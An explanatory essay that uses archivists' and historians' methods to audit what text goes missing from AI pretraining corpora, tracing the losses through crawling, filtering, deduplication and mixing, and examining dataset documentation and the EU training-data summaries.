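# Auditing what is missing from AI training corpora with the methods of archivists and historians

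## Training corpora, source criticism and archival silence

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from examples. Its pretraining corpus is the text on which developers first train it, before they tune it for use as a chatbot or coding assistant. Most such corpora come largely from the public web and contain trillions of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads as single units. Developers who describe their corpora at all tend to list what went in but seldom record what stayed out or why.

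Historians and archivists are used to working with incomplete records. Most of what people did left no document, most documents have perished, and the rest passed through officials, heirs and collectors, who chose what to keep. Historians developed rules for judging surviving sources, and archivists developed rules for choosing, keeping and describing records. An audit of missing training text could borrow from both, and Meera Desai and colleagues have already described pretraining corpora as informal archives. Whether the methods carry over depends a good deal on how developers make a corpus.

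### How developers make a corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of the models' training corpus, which outsiders can download. Web pages supply about three quarters of the tokens, and the number of pages fell at every processing step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion |
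| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling into the final mix | 3.15 billion |

The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, up to the end of 2024. Common Crawl is a public archive that a foundation builds with a crawler, software that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. The snapshots are not a random sample of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Common Crawl grew from a crowdsourced list of starting addresses and leans towards English and towards wikis, news sites and blogs.

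Next, an extraction program takes what looks like readable prose from each web page and leaves out the code, menus and advertisements. Scanned books and other page images need optical character recognition software, which turns pictures of letters into characters. The Olmo team ran such software on a separate collection of academic PDFs and excluded any document in which the software failed on more than one page in 250. If applied to scanned books, the same rule would exclude a faded or badly printed volume, whatever its contents.

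The team then filtered out addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, as well as documents that were too short or too long, or had too many symbols, too few letters or too much internal repetition. It used a language identifier, a small classifier that predicts what language a text is in, to keep only documents with English text. Many developers also filter for toxicity. For C4, an older corpus, Google relied on lists of banned domains and offensive words, according to Ziems and colleagues.

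Copies made up most of what was left. The Olmo team found exact copies by computing a hash for each document, a short code that in practice matches only when the text matches. For near-copies it used MinHash, which reduces each document to a compact signature of its overlapping word sequences so that a computer can find similar documents without comparing every pair. The team kept the most recently crawled document in each cluster of near-copies. Mistakes are inevitable at this scale, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes accepting some false positives (distinct documents deleted as copies) in return for a pipeline fast enough to rerun whenever new data comes in.

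Mixing, the last step, determines how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers of "quality". The classifier that assigned the tiers had been trained with chatbot conversations and forum explanations as its examples of good text. The team then sampled the tiers unequally. In one example, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

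About 1.2% of the crawled documents reached the model, but this figure overstates the loss, because deleting exact copies removed some 26 billion documents and hardly any distinct text. The effect of the filters is harder to judge, because the 214 billion documents they discarded include an unknown number of duplicates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Meituan, give a cleaner comparison in *CuraWeb* because they removed exact copies and non-English pages before filtering. Of the 39.1 billion documents that remained, a conventional set of rules would have kept 32.6%, while their revised set kept 87.3%. One conventional rule rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes mathematics as well as garbled text. The engineers' choice of thresholds therefore determined whether more than 20 billion documents passed this stage, though a classifier later removed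 about a third of the documents that the revised rules had kept.

### What historians ask of a source

Source criticism is the historian's examination of where a document comes from, who made it and how far to trust it. It took its modern form largely in nineteenth-century Germany, where Leopold von Ranke published his first history in 1824 with a separate volume that critically analysed the sources. Ernst Bernheim codified the method in his *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889). *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1906), the English version of a French handbook of 1898, divides source criticism into external and internal criticism.

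In external criticism, the historian establishes who wrote a document, where and when, and whether the text has survived intact. The clues include handwriting, vocabulary, legal formulas and the events the author mentions. The handbook cites as a warning the mathematician Michel Chasles, to whom the forger Vrain-Lucas offered letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. The two Frenchmen considered a document worthless as evidence if nothing could be said about its author, place or date. In internal criticism, the historian examines the contents to work out what the author meant, then whether the author was in a position to know, was careful, and had a reason to deceive.

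Much of a training corpus would fail the external part of source criticism. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with those behind four well-known corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and finds that none of the four extracts metadata such as the date of publication. A corpus may keep the web address and the crawl date, but a crawler can fetch a page many years after it was written. The Olmo team keeps the most recently crawled of several near-copies, whereas an editor of manuscripts looks for the copy closest to the original.

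Historians also compare witnesses, which are copies or accounts that carry information about the original. The handbook warns against choosing a reading by the number of witnesses that support it. Suppose twenty manuscripts of a text survive, eighteen with one reading and two with another. If scribes copied seventeen of the eighteen from the remaining one, the majority reading has only one independent witness. Shared mistakes reveal this kind of copying, because independent copyists are unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places.

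*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) combines multilingual corpora from different groups, most of them derived from web crawls, treats each corpus as an independent source, and takes agreement between them as a sign of quality. This is a sensible way to find pages that several filters let through, but the corpora are not independent evidence of what exists on the web. A newspaper may be missing from ten corpora that all descend from Common Crawl because the crawler missed it once. In that case, the ten corpora support an argument from silence, the inference that something never existed because no source mentions it, no better than one of them would.

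### What archivists do with records

Cook (2011), in *The Archive(s) Is a Foreign Country*, distinguished historians, who concentrate on the moment someone first wrote a document, from archivists, who concentrate on what happened to it afterwards, including what archivists themselves did to it.

Archivists' central concept is provenance, which covers who created a body of records, the context in which they arose, and who has held them since. It leads to *respect des fonds*, a rule French officials laid down in 1841. Archivists must keep one creator's records together, as a *fonds*, rather than redistribute them by subject among other people's papers. A letter in a ministry's file is easier to understand next to the letter it answers. In machine learning, provenance usually refers to a dataset rather than one creator's records. Ziems and colleagues define data provenance as the record of a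 dataset's origins, history and transformations, which may leave out the individual writers and institutions. Corpus builders also do roughly what *respect des fonds* forbids. The Olmo team sorts text by topic and quality and samples the resulting groups at different rates, which separates a newspaper's council reports from its football results.

Appraisal, the decision about which records are worth keeping, can exclude most of them. Verne Harris, in *Claiming Less, Delivering More* (1997), reported that South Africa's National Archives, then his employer, aimed to preserve 5% of all public records. A quality filter does a similar job with much less context. An archivist can judge a whole series of files in light of the work of the office that produced it, whereas the filter scores each page on its own, usually from its wording and layout.

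Readers then need a finding aid, the inventory, catalogue or index that tells them what an archive holds. A poor one can hide records that the archive has kept. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) worked on about 10,000 surviving wills from the Dutch East India Company, totalling over 53,000 pages. Dutch archivists had indexed them in the nineteenth century by the name of the person making the will, and listed only European men. The index omits wives who made joint wills with their husbands, as well as the enslaved people who appear in the wills as beneficiaries, debtors or property. Luthra and colleagues released more than 68,000 annotations so that others could train software to find these people, which was possible only because the wills still existed.

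Archivists have a name for such gaps. The Society of American Archivists defines an archival silence as a gap in the historical record, deliberate or not, that results from absent or distorted documentation. The idea owes much to Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995). Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, held that silences enter history at four moments:

- the making of sources, when someone records an event or fails to
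- the making of archives, when someone assembles the records
- the making of narratives, when a historian retrieves some records and leaves others
- the moment of "retrospective significance", when a society settles what counts as its history

(The Society's dictionary misquotes the last one as "introspective significance". Any later writer who repeats that word has very probably copied the dictionary and not the book, which is exactly how editors trace the descent of manuscripts.)

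Silences that arise at different moments need different repairs. In one chapter, Trouillot tells the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, simply by repositioning evidence that was already available. That would not have worked for the revolution as a whole. Contemporaries found a successful slave revolution unthinkable, so the sources they wrote already treated it as insignificant, and no neglected document could correct that.

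Harris reached a similar view from inside an archive. Even if South Africa had preserved every record ever generated there, he argued, the records would offer only a sliver of a window into the country's experience. Officials destroy much of the record, on purpose or through neglect, which leaves a sliver of a sliver. Archivists select from what remains, so researchers get "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". In a later article, *The archival sliver* (2002), Harris wrote that an estimated 44 tons of paper and microfilm were destroyed at the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service within six to eight months in 1993. He added that archivists seldom describe even the last sliver more than partially.

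### Five stages at which text goes missing

For a training corpus it helps to distinguish five stages of loss. They correspond only loosely to the older schemes.

| Stage of loss | Nearest layer in Harris | Nearest moment in Trouillot |
|---|---|---|
| Never written down | Experience outside any record | Making of sources |
| Written but not preserved or put online | Destruction, then selection by archivists | Making of archives |
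| Online but not collected | Selection by archivists | Making of archives |
| Collected but filtered out | Selection by archivists | Making of archives |
| Kept but too scarce to matter | Kept but barely described | Making of narratives |

Three stages fall under the making of archives because text on its way to a model passes through several archives in a row: a library, a website, a crawl and a filtered dataset. Retrospective significance has no row. Its closest equivalent may be the choice of benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers decide what a model ought to know, and this choice influences the filters and the mix of data from the beginning. Trouillot cautioned that his moments overlap in real time and are tools for thinking, and the same is true of these stages.

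An invented case makes them concrete. Imagine a weekly newspaper, founded in 1921 and still going, in a minority language with 40,000 speakers.

The editors of the town newspaper have always covered the council and the cattle market. The workers at the fish cannery speak a dialect rather different from the newspaper's, and nobody has ever written down what they say to one another. Inspecting any corpus will not reveal this gap, so an auditor would have to learn about it from people who know the town.

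In 1954 a flood destroys the newspaper's own set of back issues. A regional library has about two thirds of them but, for copyright reasons, scans only those printed before 1940. The remaining print-era issues are now either lost or available only on paper.

The scans can only be reached through a search form, so a crawler has no links to follow. The newspaper also has a website with 6,000 articles, but few other sites link to it, so the crawler fetches only 900 of the articles.

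A multilingual pipeline now processes the 900, all of which an English-only pipeline like the Olmo team's would discard. The language identifier mistakes 500 for a larger neighbouring language, and a later check rejects them as bad examples of it. This part is realistic. Ziems and colleagues note that filtering tends to remove low-resource languages and minority dialects because language identification is unreliable for them. A minimum length of 50 words removes 60 death notices. MinHash deletes another 40 notices as near-copies because they differ only in names and dates, which are their whole value to a family historian.

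That leaves 300 articles, perhaps 150,000 tokens, or one token in 40 million in a corpus of six trillion. The Olmo team reasons that small sources, however valuable, may have no impact at the pretraining stage, and English Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up just 0.04% of its mix. Some of the 300 articles might not even be used in training. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model with a fully auditable training run, reports a mix of about 450 billion tokens and a training budget of 400 billion, so roughly a ninth of the mix never reached the model.

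The loss from the flood cannot be remedied, but the others can. The library could publish its scans as ordinary linked pages, and developers could retrain the language identifier or repeat the 300 articles several times in the training mix.

### Absence, underrepresentation and the right mix

The articles that the flood, the crawler or the filters removed are absent. Absence is a yes-or-no property of a particular text, and with a full copy of the corpus an auditor can in principle check it. The 300 survivors are present, and the most anyone can say is that the corpus underrepresents their language. This is a claim about a ratio:

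*R* = (the language's share of the corpus) ÷ (the language's share of a reference population)

A value below 1 means underrepresentation. The auditor chooses the reference population, which can be any body of texts, works or speakers, and different choices can give opposite results without any error in the arithmetic. Suppose a corpus of six trillion tokens contains ten million in the newspaper's language, from all sources, or about 1.7 per million. The language's 40,000 speakers are 5 per million of the world's eight billion people, so *R* is about one third. But if only one web page in ten million is in the language, *R* measured against the web is about 17. A list of the languages in a corpus also doesn't show how much text each one has. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, covers 101 languages, but Ziems and colleagues observe that it covers many of them very thinly.

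Developers do not behave as if there were a correct mix of sources to measure a corpus against. The *OPEN-1B* team weighted each source by its size on disk. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixes, scored them on a set of tests, and used the scores to predict which mix would do best on those tests. The predicted mix raised the share of science and software text and repeated a collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times. When the team changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or code, it got a different mix each time.

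Whether filtering helps at all depends on the model's size and how long it trains. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl with and without standard filters. An English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full DCLM recipe left 2.1%. Small models did better on filtered text, but sufficiently large models that trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered pool. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, unfiltered text might become better at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, though this extrapolates from samples of at most ten billion tokens. They also evaluated the models mainly on how well they predicted three collections of mostly English text, so the result is not evidence that an unfiltered corpus serves speakers of other languages well.

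Archivists are in the same position with their 5%. No theory of records establishes that figure over 4% or 10%, so they have to defend whatever figure they choose by giving reasons for it. An auditor can find that a corpus lacks most of what the newspaper printed, or that it contains less text in the newspaper's language than the number of speakers would suggest. Whether either gap is a defect depends on what the model is for. A developer of a coding assistant may reasonably not care, but a school that wants to teach in the language has good reason to.

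## Dataset documentation judged by archival standards

The easiest way to look for gaps in a corpus is to read its makers' documentation, much as a historian starts with an archive's finding aid. Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing datasets since 2018, and European Union law now requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Nearly all of this documentation describes what a corpus contains, so an auditor has to infer what is missing, if that is possible.

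### Datasheets, data statements and finding aids

Makers of electronic components supply each one with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. They drew up about fifty questions for a dataset's makers, from why they built it to who will maintain it. Four bear directly on missing data ("instance" is their word for one item, in a text corpus usually a document):

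- "Was there a specific gap that needed to be filled?"
- "Does the dataset contain all possible instances or is it a sample"? If it is a sample, what is the larger set, and how well does the sample represent it?
- "Is any information missing from individual instances?"
- Did the makers save the "raw" data as well as the cleaned version?

The question about samples is the most useful, because nobody can answer it without naming a reference population. For most web corpora, an accurate answer would be that they are samples of Common Crawl, which is itself a sample of the web, and that no one knows how representative either is. For the question about missing information, Gebru and colleagues tell respondents to leave out anything removed on purpose, so the answer would cover a novel whose last chapters failed to download, but not a million pages that a filter rejected. Filters belong under preprocessing,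 where a developer can describe one in detail without identifying any page it removed. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance and do not prove what a dataset contains.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, took their model from psychology and medicine, where researchers describe the people they study. A data statement covers the speakers' ages, genders and native languages, the situation in which they spoke or wrote, and the variety of language, which can be as specific as the English of a particular town. It also has a curation rationale, in which the dataset's makers explain which texts they chose and why. Bender and Friedman recognised that the makers of a web corpus usually cannot know who wrote it, but argued that an explicit "not available" still gives readers a better picture than a blank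 entry.

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) went further in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They list identifying gaps among the purposes of a data statement, ask for the reasons behind each filter, and add a section for problems the makers encountered but did not solve. However, one of their rules is worse for an auditor than the 2018 scheme. When dataset C comes from B and B from A, the makers of C should describe only B, whereas the 2018 scheme attached the source datasets' own statements as an appendix. Much web text reaches a model through a chain like this, and if the makers of B wrote nothing, the documentation goes back no further than B.

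A good finding aid records much of the same information as a datasheet, such as who produced the records and who has held them since. But it describes the collection at several levels, from the whole down to the series, the file and sometimes the single letter, while a datasheet describes billions of pages as one unit. ISAD(G), the international standard for archival description, also has an element for appraisal and destruction, where archivists record what they threw away. The nearest equivalent in a data statement is the description of filters, which gives the filtering rules but doesn't record what they removed.

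Documentation questions are useful only if dataset creators answer them. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that on public repositories the section on a dataset's uses is the most complete, followed by the one on its motivation. The sections on collection and processing, the steps at which a corpus loses text, are the least complete, and often there is no information on these steps at all.

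### Corpora as informal archives

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, thought that better forms would not be enough. In their view, machine learning researchers often collect in a "laissez-faire" way, taking whatever is available in bulk, while archivists intervene at every stage. They drew lessons under five headings:

- Consent: let communities collect and label their own records.
- Inclusivity: publish a mission statement saying what the collection is for.
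- Power: share costs among institutions, so that small ones can take part.
- Transparency: record what the collectors add and what they reject.
- Ethics and privacy: employ professional collectors who answer to a code of conduct.

Their example of transparency is the Hoover Archives at Stanford. Committees there write a mission statement, then a more specific policy on what to collect, what not to collect and where to look. Archivists appraise each group of papers for its fit with the mission, rarity, authenticity and value to future generations. They then go through the papers one by one or folder by folder, and may discard some as private or irrelevant.

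An audit of gaps depends most on the mission statement. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe is committed to documenting women's lives. If it held nothing on women who worked in factories, a critic could call that a failure by the library's own standard. A corpus whose makers wanted "diverse, high-quality text" has no such standard, so the critic has to supply one.

Archival review could be adapted to a corpus of trillions of tokens, even though no committee can read that much text. The Hoover committees do not read the papers themselves, but set the policy that others apply. A corpus team could do the same by writing down what it hopes to collect, who approved each filter and what they expected to lose. Jo and Gebru admit that archival review costs money and slows collection, but this record might take a few pages.

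In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) applied the comparison to language models. They call pretraining corpora informal archives, meaning varied collections that give people access to knowledge but are built without the archivist's procedures. On this view, filtering is a form of appraisal, and the engineers who choose a filter decide whose writing matters, even if they don't think of it that way. Desai and colleagues compared four well-known corpora. The table gives the parts of their comparison that concern gaps.

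| Corpus | Makers | Selection of web pages | What the makers offered outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI | Pages linked from Reddit with at least 3 "karma" (net votes) | A list of the most frequent domains; the corpus itself never released |
| The Pile | Volunteers, later EleutherAI | An off-the-shelf filter for Common Crawl | Descriptions of each part, some code, reasons for some exclusions |
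| ROOTS | BigScience, over 1,000 researchers | Rules against repetitive pages, leftover page code and flagged words | An account of decisions, a search tool, large parts to download |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | Rules partly taken from earlier corpora; toxicity filters | An account of decisions, the code, an exploration tool, the corpus |

These offerings differ in what they let an auditor conclude. A site on OpenAI's list was in WebText, but a site missing from the list may have been too small to make it. With the ROOTS search tool, a newspaper's editors can look for their own articles, but if they find none, they still don't know whether a crawler missed them or a filter removed them. With Dolma's code, an auditor can also run the newspaper's pages through the same filters and see which one removes them. The result is close to an archivist's record of destruction, except that the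 auditor has to produce it.

Desai and colleagues want developers to document how and why they excluded text, even when they cannot share the data. They want the same from Common Crawl, whose choices affect everyone who builds on its data. Corpora don't stay with their first users. People have copied C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 data, so often that this month of the web is unlikely to be lost. Such reuse weakens the objection that developers owe outsiders no such account because a corpus serves one training run, while an archive serves unknown future readers.

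### Provenance and licences

Provenance has changed more than any other archival idea in its move to machine learning. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration, traces AI datasets to their sources and records who made them and their licence terms. In this work, "creator" tends to mean a person or institution with rights to protect, such as a writer who might sue or the university that released a dataset.

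The archival principle of *respect des fonds* also assigns each body of records to one creator, but many archivists have since abandoned the idea of a single creator. The archivist Tom Nesmith used the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Under the old rule, Steinbruck is its creator and there is little more to record about its provenance. Nesmith argued that its provenance also includes the Aboriginal communities who were already writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who helped turn it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

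The same widening would help an auditor of web text. A forum's moderators delete posts before any crawler arrives, and its owner decides how long old threads stay online. Annotators may label the examples used to train a filter. Any of these people can be the reason a text is missing, though they usually hold no right that a licence would mention.

Tracing licences is practical because a licence is a short document that either permits a use or doesn't, so a small team can check a great many of them. Nobody could give every dataset the attention that Nesmith gave to one journal. Neglecting licences can also leave researchers without access to a corpus. The Pile went offline after a takedown notice over Books3, a collection of pirated books that it included, and outsiders can't study the gaps in a corpus that is gone. Licence tracing therefore helps to preserve the evidence for a wider audit,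 but it can't replace that audit, because even a complete record of licences covers only the material that somebody chose to include.

### BookCorpus as a historical source

BookCorpus shows how much ordinary source criticism can reveal about a badly documented corpus. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT presented it in 2015 with six summary statistics and a short paragraph of description. They had gathered 11,038 free books from the web, each with more than 20,000 words, in 16 genres. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) provides a full datasheet for the corpus.

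An audit of BookCorpus began with who made it and why. The 2015 paper that introduced the corpus has seven authors and does not specify which of them collected the books, or exactly when. Its acknowledgements name Google, Samsung, the US Office of Naval Research and two Canadian funding bodies. The team wanted sentences from novels to train a model that could match dialogue in film subtitles to the right passage in a book. The choice of novels hardly mattered for that task. The corpus then came to be used as a sample of English for training language models. Google used it for BERT, OpenAI used it for early GPT models, and more than thirty influential language models have now drawn on it.

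The books came from Smashwords, a website where people publish their own ebooks, so every author had published something, although the dataset's makers described them as "yet unpublished authors". Many of the books carry a notice that restricts copying. One sentence, which tells readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy, occurs 788 times.

Bandy and Vincent then checked whether the surviving copy of BookCorpus was faithful to the original. The makers had stopped distributing the dataset, so Bandy and Vincent obtained the files through a security hole in the makers' website and then reported the hole. One set of files matches the published count of 984,846,357 words exactly. The separate files for each book contain about 173 million fewer words, a difference Bandy and Vincent could only partly explain. They also could not establish that Google trained BERT on this version.

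Their inspection then turned up several things that the original paragraph gave no hint of:

- Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books are distinct, and 2,930 of those appear more than once. The copies they describe sit in different genre folders, which suggests that the software saved a book once for each genre it was listed under.
- Ninety-eight files are empty, and 655 fall short of the supposed minimum of 20,000 words.
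- Romance makes up 26.1% of BookCorpus but 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021.

The last comparison needs care because the site's categories must have changed between BookCorpus and the 2021 listing. BookCorpus has 600 books in a "Vampires" category and the 2021 listing has none, yet a self-publishing site with over 400,000 titles certainly has vampire novels. Some of the other differences may also come from labelling, and the BookCorpus figures include duplicates.

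The 2021 listing is also incomplete. Bandy and Vincent found 411,826 books, while Smashwords reported over 565,000. They suspect the difference comes from a default setting that hides erotica from visitors. The makers of BookCorpus did not mention this setting, so they may well have left it on too. In that case, both lists lack the same books, and comparing them would not show that those books are missing.

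Bandy and Vincent also made an arithmetic slip. To estimate the number of authors, they multiplied the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords by the number of books in the corpus, but they transposed two digits and used 7,815 instead of 7,185. This gave about 3,490 authors instead of about 3,210. Readers can correct the mistake because Bandy and Vincent published their calculation. The 2015 paper contains no comparable working, so two other researchers had to rely on a security hole to find the duplicates.

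The selection rule is the most valuable fact in the datasheet for an auditor looking for gaps. The makers took only free English books above a minimum length from one website, Smashwords, so an auditor can infer without searching that the dataset lacks books that cost money, short stories, and everything by conventional publishers. The 7,185 books were about 2% of what Smashwords had in 2014, and the Library of Congress had catalogued over 23 million. A list of the 7,185 titles would have been longer and would not have made these gaps obvious.

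### What developers disclose in 2026

BookCorpus was small enough for two people to inspect, but outsiders cannot see the training corpora of most current models and depend on what developers publish. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later, and models placed on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission published the required form in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which aims at a "common minimal baseline".

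*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page form. The provider gives some general information, then lists its public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The final part, on data processing, covers only respect for copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. It does not cover quality filters, language identification or deduplication, which discard most of a crawl. For crawled text, the provider names its crawler and the largest domains, about the top tenth by volume. The minority-language newspaper in the earlier example would not appear on such a list even if the model had trained on all 900 of its crawled articles.

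California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data and state whether any of it is under copyright and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. As with the EU form, a developer can complete every item without identifying anything it left out.

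Blankvoort and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin broke the EU form into 242 checks and scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. By January 2026 they had found only four summaries, plus a similar file from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights, while the Microsoft file got 33% and 25%.

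These scores measure how well someone filled in the form. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, received full marks for its sections on public datasets and crawled text because it had nothing to declare there. The scores received only a light check, because the second assessor worked from the first assessor's scores, and the two recorded no disagreements.

Enforcement led to more summaries. Five days after it began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the same Dublin group had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. Most received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Although the form requests the names of crawled domains, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most declared that they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but left out the version. Each version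 is a public snapshot, so if a provider named it, the newspaper's editors could check whether it included their pages. A page missing from it cannot have reached the model through that snapshot.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines whether disclosure improves as developers release new models. It assesses 41 releases from 17 model families, all with downloadable weights, on 24 yes-or-no indicators from the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. Developers' scores on that index rose in 2024 and fell back in 2025, with persistent gaps on data and computing power. GPT-5.6 drafted the scores for the 41 releases, and Islam and Zaman checked every one.

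The average release met 8.9 of the 24 requirements. The 14 whose developers also shared data and code met between 14 and 18, and the other 27 met between 1 and 10. Out of 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta, for instance, named the sources of Llama 1's training text and gave the proportion of each, but published no equivalent for later versions. The indicators also differ widely in how often developers meet them:

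| Requirement | Releases that met it, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Stages of training | 41 |
| Size of the data | 37 |
| Breakdown by domain | 3 |
| Breakdown by language | 2 |
| Overlap with test questions | 0 |

To calculate how far a language is underrepresented, an auditor needs to know its share of the corpus, but only two of the 41 releases came with an adequate breakdown. Without one, the auditor has to count the languages independently, which is possible only if the corpus is open.

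Like careful historians, Islam and Zaman do not conclude that a developer did not do something just because nobody wrote it down. A zero in their tables means only that the documents did not meet the requirement.

### Reading a disclosure as a source

A summary of training data is a document with an author and a purpose, so internal criticism applies to it too. Developers should know what they trained on, but the person who fills in a legal form may be several steps away from the engineers. Some errors are careless, as when Hugging Face put its answer about synthetic data in the wrong field of an otherwise good summary. Motive is a bigger problem, because naming a source gives its owner grounds to sue and shows competitors how the model was made. According to the AI Accountability Lab, none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appears in any of the summaries.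 Their absence does not prove that the developers used those sources, which is for the courts to decide, but the summaries are least informative about the sources that would be riskiest to disclose.

When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones.

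Vague wording deserves as much suspicion as silence. The Dublin group quotes Anthropic as saying that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft as saying that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Both statements could be true whatever the company did, so neither is evidence of what it did. Historians give more weight to statements that go against the author's interest. By that test, The Pile's documentation is unusually credible because its makers named Books3, the part that later brought the takedown notice. That outcome may discourage other developers from being as open.

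The assessors have motives too. The Dublin researchers want strict enforcement of the AI Act, and the Mozilla Foundation funded their framework. The researchers also count optional fields as mandatory, which lowers the grades of providers who did only what the law requires. Their figure of 20 missing summaries depends on which models need their own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether Sol's summary counts as missing depends on how different the two models are. These objections don't cast doubt on the count of 39, since anyone can look for the documents.

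### Why a truthful list does not reveal omissions

Suppose a developer honestly and accurately reports that its corpus comes from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, covers a hundred languages and contains six trillion tokens, and that it filtered the data for quality. The corpus includes the 300 articles from the newspaper in the earlier example. Without them, the corpus would be smaller by one part in 40 million, and the developer would publish the same summary. Because the summary is true of both versions, no reader could tell from it that the newspaper was missing.

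Even if the developer listed every website in the corpus, only someone who already knew the newspaper existed and thought to look for it would notice that it was missing. An inventory lists only what is in the corpus, so the auditor has to find the names of missing sources elsewhere.

Records of what was rejected would help more than longer inventories. A simple way to provide them is to publish a random sample of discarded pages, but a sample is likely to miss small sources. If the Olmo team's 214 billion discards had included the 560 articles that the newspaper lost to the language check and the minimum length, a random sample of one million discards would have had about one chance in 400 of containing any of them.

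A tally by website would work better. For each site, the developer would publish how many pages entered and left each step. The newspaper's line would show 900 pages fetched, 400 left after language identification, 340 after the length rule and 300 after deduplication. Its editors could see that the language identifier removed 500 of the 600 missing pages. The pipeline already makes these decisions page by page, so the developer would only have to count them. A company that fears lawsuits would be reluctant to publish the table, since it also lists every site the company copied. Makers of open corpora release the text anyway, so publishing the table would add much less risk for them.

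Even this tally would cover only the 900 pages the crawler fetched. The other 5,100 articles on the newspaper's website would not appear in any of the developer's records. An auditor would need the newspaper's own index to learn about them, and the library's catalogue to learn about the issues that survive only on paper.

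## Texts that never reach the corpus

The 5,100 newspaper articles that the crawler missed at least exist as web pages. Most of what people have said and written is harder to collect, because it survives only in memory or on paper, is on a site that crawlers rarely visit, or belongs to someone who has asked crawlers not to collect it. Where the owner has asked for this, the absence may not need a remedy.

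### Speech, paper and bad scans

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compare the strength of 7,613 living languages in daily life with their presence online. They measured strength by numbers of native speakers and a scale of how reliably parents pass the language on, and online presence by counting web pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets, models and entries in language archives. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has far less text online than its size would suggest, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has far more. They class 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", which are strong offline and nearly absent online. They attribute the pattern to colonial rule and a later lack of investment in digital infrastructure, which left communities with strong oral traditions but no digital record of them.

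The 27% needs care. Khanna and Li describe these as about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers, but a language qualifies by being above the median in vitality and below it in online presence, which takes nothing like a million speakers. They also identified the language of web pages with two classifiers, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions recognise fewer than 200 languages. For most of the 7,613, the software would have found no pages whether or not any existed. (Both classifiers know Javanese and Icelandic, so that comparison does not suffer from the problem.)

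Writing on paper must also be scanned and then converted to text by character recognition software. Libraries have scanned only a small part of even the British press. Print is easier for the software than handwriting, in which letters run together and vary from one writer to the next. To read handwriting, the software usually needs pages that people have already transcribed from similar hands, and few bundles of family letters will ever justify that work.

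Text-recognition errors can hide a document even after it is scanned. If the software misreads one character in 20 at random, an eight-letter surname has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of being transcribed correctly. On a faded page where the software misreads one character in five, the chance falls to 17%, so someone searching for a cannery worker by name would miss about five mentions out of six. Real errors cluster, which leaves some pages nearly clean and others almost unsearchable.

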